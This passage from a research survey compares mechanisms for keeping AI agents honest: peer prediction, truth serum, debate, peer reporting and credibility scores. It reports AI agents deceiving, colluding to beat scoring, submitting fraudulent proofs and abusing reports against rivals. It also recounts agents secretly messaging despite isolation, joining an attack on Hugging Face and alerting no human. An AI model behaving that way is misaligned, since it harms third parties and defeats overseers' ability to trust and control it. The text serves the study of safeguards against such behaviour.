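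If the manufacturer paid advisers for agreeing with each other, an adviser with a poor result would earn more on average by lying, because the other adviser is still more likely to report a good result (54%) than a poor one (46%). Peer prediction instead turns each report into an implied forecast of the other adviser's report, then scores that forecast with a proper scoring rule. Miller and colleagues use the logarithm of the forecast probability of the other adviser's actual report. The table shows the average score of an adviser whose inspection had a poor result.

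| Report | Forecast that the other reports "good" | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| "Poor" (honest) | 54% | 0.54 × ln 0.54 + 0.46 × ln 0.46 = −0.69 |
| "Good" (false) | 71% | 0.54 × ln 0.71 + 0.46 × ln 0.29 = −0.75 |

Honesty is only slightly better. If the adviser also gains 1 when the supplier gets the order, the manufacturer has to multiply the payments by roughly 15 to outweigh that gain. Miller and colleagues suggest scaling up payments when raters have a conflict of interest, and collecting bonds in advance so that raters can't avoid the penalty for a bad score. The manufacturer still has to know roughly how large the conflict is.

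The bigger weakness is that the advisers can coordinate. Honesty is the best strategy for each adviser only if the other is honest too. If both always report "good", whatever they found, each scores ln 0.71, or −0.34, every time. When both are honest, they average −0.63. Two hostile advisers who lie together would therefore score higher than two honest ones.

Peer prediction also requires the manufacturer to know how often inspections go well. *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) describes a method that avoids this requirement. The method asks each respondent for their own answer and a prediction of how the others will answer, then rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted.

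For example, suppose 30% of advisers say a delivery will be late, when the group predicted that only 15% would. The answer "late" scores ln(30/15), or 0.69, while "on time" scores ln(70/85), or −0.19. An adviser in the minority can therefore do well by being honest, whereas scoring by agreement would punish it. The method assumes that people who hold an opinion expect it to be more common than others do. It also assumes that most respondents are honest, so a large enough group of liars can still defeat it.

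Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted peer prediction to language models. A small model, the "expert", estimates how likely one model's answer is, first without any help and then after reading a second model's answer. The second model's score is

log(probability after reading its answer) − log(probability before)

A model earns a reward only if its answer helps the expert predict. If every model always gave the same answer and the expert knew this, none would earn a reward, so the simplest kind of collusion wouldn't work.

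The researchers first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert model had only 135 million parameters and nobody told it which answers were correct. The same training with a 7-billion-parameter LLM judge restored less. Unlike most studies of these mechanisms, this one changed what a model said. It measured accuracy rather than lying, but the model's accuracy had fallen because it had learned to deceive.

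Weak experts often worked better than strong ones. A weak expert can't answer the question itself, so it relies more on the answer it reads, and a misleading answer damages its prediction more. Qiu and colleagues also tested models with about 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, and scores from a 0.5-billion-parameter expert had a correlation of 0.19 with correctness, compared with −0.16 for a 7-billion-parameter expert. By contrast, a much stronger model can fool a judge that has to assess it directly, and LLM judges did worse than chance with deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size.

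How well the method works also depends on the subject. Across different kinds of maths questions, higher average scores went with higher accuracy (a correlation of 0.80). In the humanities there was almost no relation, and in general knowledge the correlation was −0.56, so higher scores tended to go with wrong answers. A group would have to test the method on questions with known answers before relying on it.

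Collusion remains a risk in practice. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, honest models scored higher when only one of the four was deceptive, but deceptive models scored higher when two or three were. With a much weaker expert, honest models still mostly scored higher, though the results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive.

Researchers have also begun to use the truth serum in training. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses the serum's score as the reward for a language model to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Outside training, the serum works only if agents have a reason to seek a high score, so a group would have to convert the score into money or influence.

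### Letting an opponent challenge the claim

In a debate, two agents argue for different answers and a judge decides between them. The hope is that lies are easier to expose than to defend, so that a judge can supervise agents that know more than it does. Each agent has a reason to look for flaws in the other's argument, so the judge doesn't have to find them itself.

Mahmud and colleagues say that debate between language models improves factual accuracy. They also point out that these experiments treat looking up evidence as help for the judge, not as something that changes what a debater gains from lying. If the experimenter assigns the sides, one debater has to defend the wrong answer however likely the judge is to see through it. Such an experiment can show that debate helps the judge filter out false claims, but not that agents lie less when they expect an opponent.

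An opponent that wants to win will attack true statements as well as false ones, so a challenge also isn't evidence of a lie. If lies are rare, most disputed claims may be true, just as most accusations from a fairly accurate judge can be false. A judge that gave less weight to every disputed claim would then mostly punish honest agents.

Debate should therefore work best when an opponent can point to something the judge can check, such as a line in a document or a failed test. The reviewers in Smith and colleagues' study approved flawed code partly because of claims that no document covered. An opponent could have pointed out that these claims were unsupported, but could not have proved them false. Most checking methods also miss facts that an agent leaves out. An opponent could mention such a fact, but only if it knows the fact and gains by revealing it.

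### Reports by other agents

Agents that work together often see misconduct long before any human does. Casheekar and Tangirala describe an experiment in which 100 agents worked as a research collective to prove mathematical conjectures. Some agents submitted fraudulent proofs, and others complained about them. The fraud continued because nobody monitored the complaint channel during the run and the agents had no tool for removing a fraudulent proof. The first submission that an automatic checker accepted earned the credit for a conjecture and removed it from the pool, so honest agents had no way to keep cheaters from benefiting.

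In other cases, agents don't report at all. In July 2026, agents from several OpenAI models found a way to exchange messages during cybersecurity tests in which they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 1,200 agents used the channel, and about 700 joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Some declined to take part, but the evaluation organisation METR, which investigated, found no sign in the transcripts it reviewed that any agent had tried to alert a human.

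When reports do have consequences, dishonest agents can use them to attack other agents. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulated marketing agents competing for attention, chatbots competing for users, and fishing companies sharing a lake. Each setting had rules, such as a ban on deceptive product claims, and agents could report one another for breaking them. Half of the agents were bad actors. Some had been trained on unrelated harmful data, such as bad medical advice or insecure code, and others were prompted to win at all costs or to abuse the reporting system.

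At first, a single report was enough to remove an agent. In the marketing and chatbot settings, the bad actors trained on harmful data used reports to remove competitors without being told to. The system removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. In the fishing setting, the same models' reports were mostly accurate, probably because overfishing by others hurt them too.

The researchers then compared this rule with four others across 12 combinations of settings and bad actors. They scored each rule on how well it removed rule-breakers while sparing the other agents. A score of 1 meant the rule did no better than removing agents at random.

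| When the system removes an agent | Times best of the five | Lowest result |
|---|---|---|
| After any report | 0 of 12 | 0.74 |
| After a small language model confirms the report | 2 of 12 | 0.92 |
| As above, but a rejected report gets the reporter removed | 5 of 12 | 0.72 |
| After a confirmed report, with each report weighted by the reporter's record | 1 of 12 | 1.25 |
| As above, with growing penalties for repeated false reports | 4 of 12 | 1.77 |

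Removing false reporters worked very well against agents instructed to abuse the system, because their false reports soon got them removed. It did badly in some other cases because it also removed good agents that made an honest mistake. The version with growing penalties was the most reliable. It did better than checking alone in 10 of the 12 combinations, which is the best evidence here that adding a credibility record to another mechanism helps.

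That record is a variant of the beta score, starting from two good reports and one bad one. With a plain beta score, an agent with 10 confirmed and 5 false reports scores 12/18, or 0.67, the same as a newcomer, so it can make one false accusation for every two true ones indefinitely. In the last version, each false report counts for more than the one before. If the first counts as 3, the second as 6 and so on, the same agent scores 0.21.

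In a long-lived group, however, this would eventually silence honest agents. If 5% of an honest agent's reports turn out to be wrong, its score falls to 0.68 after 100 reports, 0.54 after 200, and 0.38 after 400. The simulations lasted only 15 rounds, so this hardly mattered. A forgetting factor would probably solve the problem, but it would also let bad actors regain credibility.

Ye and Steinhardt measured removals but did not test whether the prospect of being reported by peers deterred agents from breaking rules. An agent can also report itself. Casheekar and Tangirala describe a training method that gives a model a separate reward for an honest confession without changing the reward for its main answer. This gives the model a reason to admit a lie but doesn't directly reduce its incentive to lie.

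### Which mechanisms combine well with credibility scores

These methods have different requirements and work against different lies, so a group can often use one where another would fail.

| Mechanism | What it needs | What it can reach | Evidence that agents lie less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility scores | Later checks and future rounds | False statements that somebody detects | Weak: in one market, sellers fabricated much less only when they also got notes telling them what to undo |
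| Checking claims | Records or tools, and a budget | False statements about checkable facts | One sender made fewer false claims but left out more |
| Fines and deposits | Proof of the lie, and money the agent can't withdraw | Any lie or omission an audit can prove | Deceptive sales fell from 13% to 3% with optional deposits |
| Peer prediction and truth serum | Several informed agents, most of them honest | False answers, even if nobody can check them | Training restored most of the accuracy one model had lost by learning to deceive |
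| Debate | An informed opponent and a capable judge | Lies and omissions an opponent can expose | None yet: experiments measure the accuracy of answers |
| Peer reporting | Witnesses, a sanction, and protection against false reports | Whatever other agents see | None yet: experiments measure removals |

Random checks pair most naturally with credibility scores, because the scores need some source of evidence. The scores can also help a group decide which agents to check most often. Trusted agents have more to lose if caught, which can justify checking them less, but their lies also sway more decisions. If a trusted agent has three times as much future influence at stake as a newcomer, a 10% chance of detection deters it as much as a 30% chance deters the newcomer. But if it also gains three times as much from each lie, the group should check both agents equally often.

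Deposits are useful where scores fail, which is with newcomers, in last rounds and when one decision is worth far more than the others. The hostile adviser that saved its lie for the order worth 20 would not have profited from it if it had to put down a deposit of more than 20 and forfeit it when the recommended supplier let the manufacturer down. Under the same rule, an honest adviser that is wrong 20% of the time would lose more than 4 on average, so the manufacturer would have to pay it at least that much for its advice. That may be worthwhile for the large order, but not for the weekly orders worth 1.

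Peer reporting also works well with scores, as long as the group keeps an agent's record as a witness separate from its record as an adviser. Peer prediction could update the scores while the group waits for outcomes, but this is riskier. If most of the agents collude, their false answers would give them more influence, which they could use before any outcome exposed them. The group could limit the damage by giving these provisional scores little weight until it has checked some of the answers.

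Debate is the hardest method to combine with credibility scores. A judge that sees the debaters' scores may just side with the one with the higher score, much as the models in *LLMs Trust Their Own* adopted wrong answers from peers with a safety credential. It would be safer to hide the scores until the judge has decided, and to update them afterward only if evidence from outside the debate confirms the verdict.
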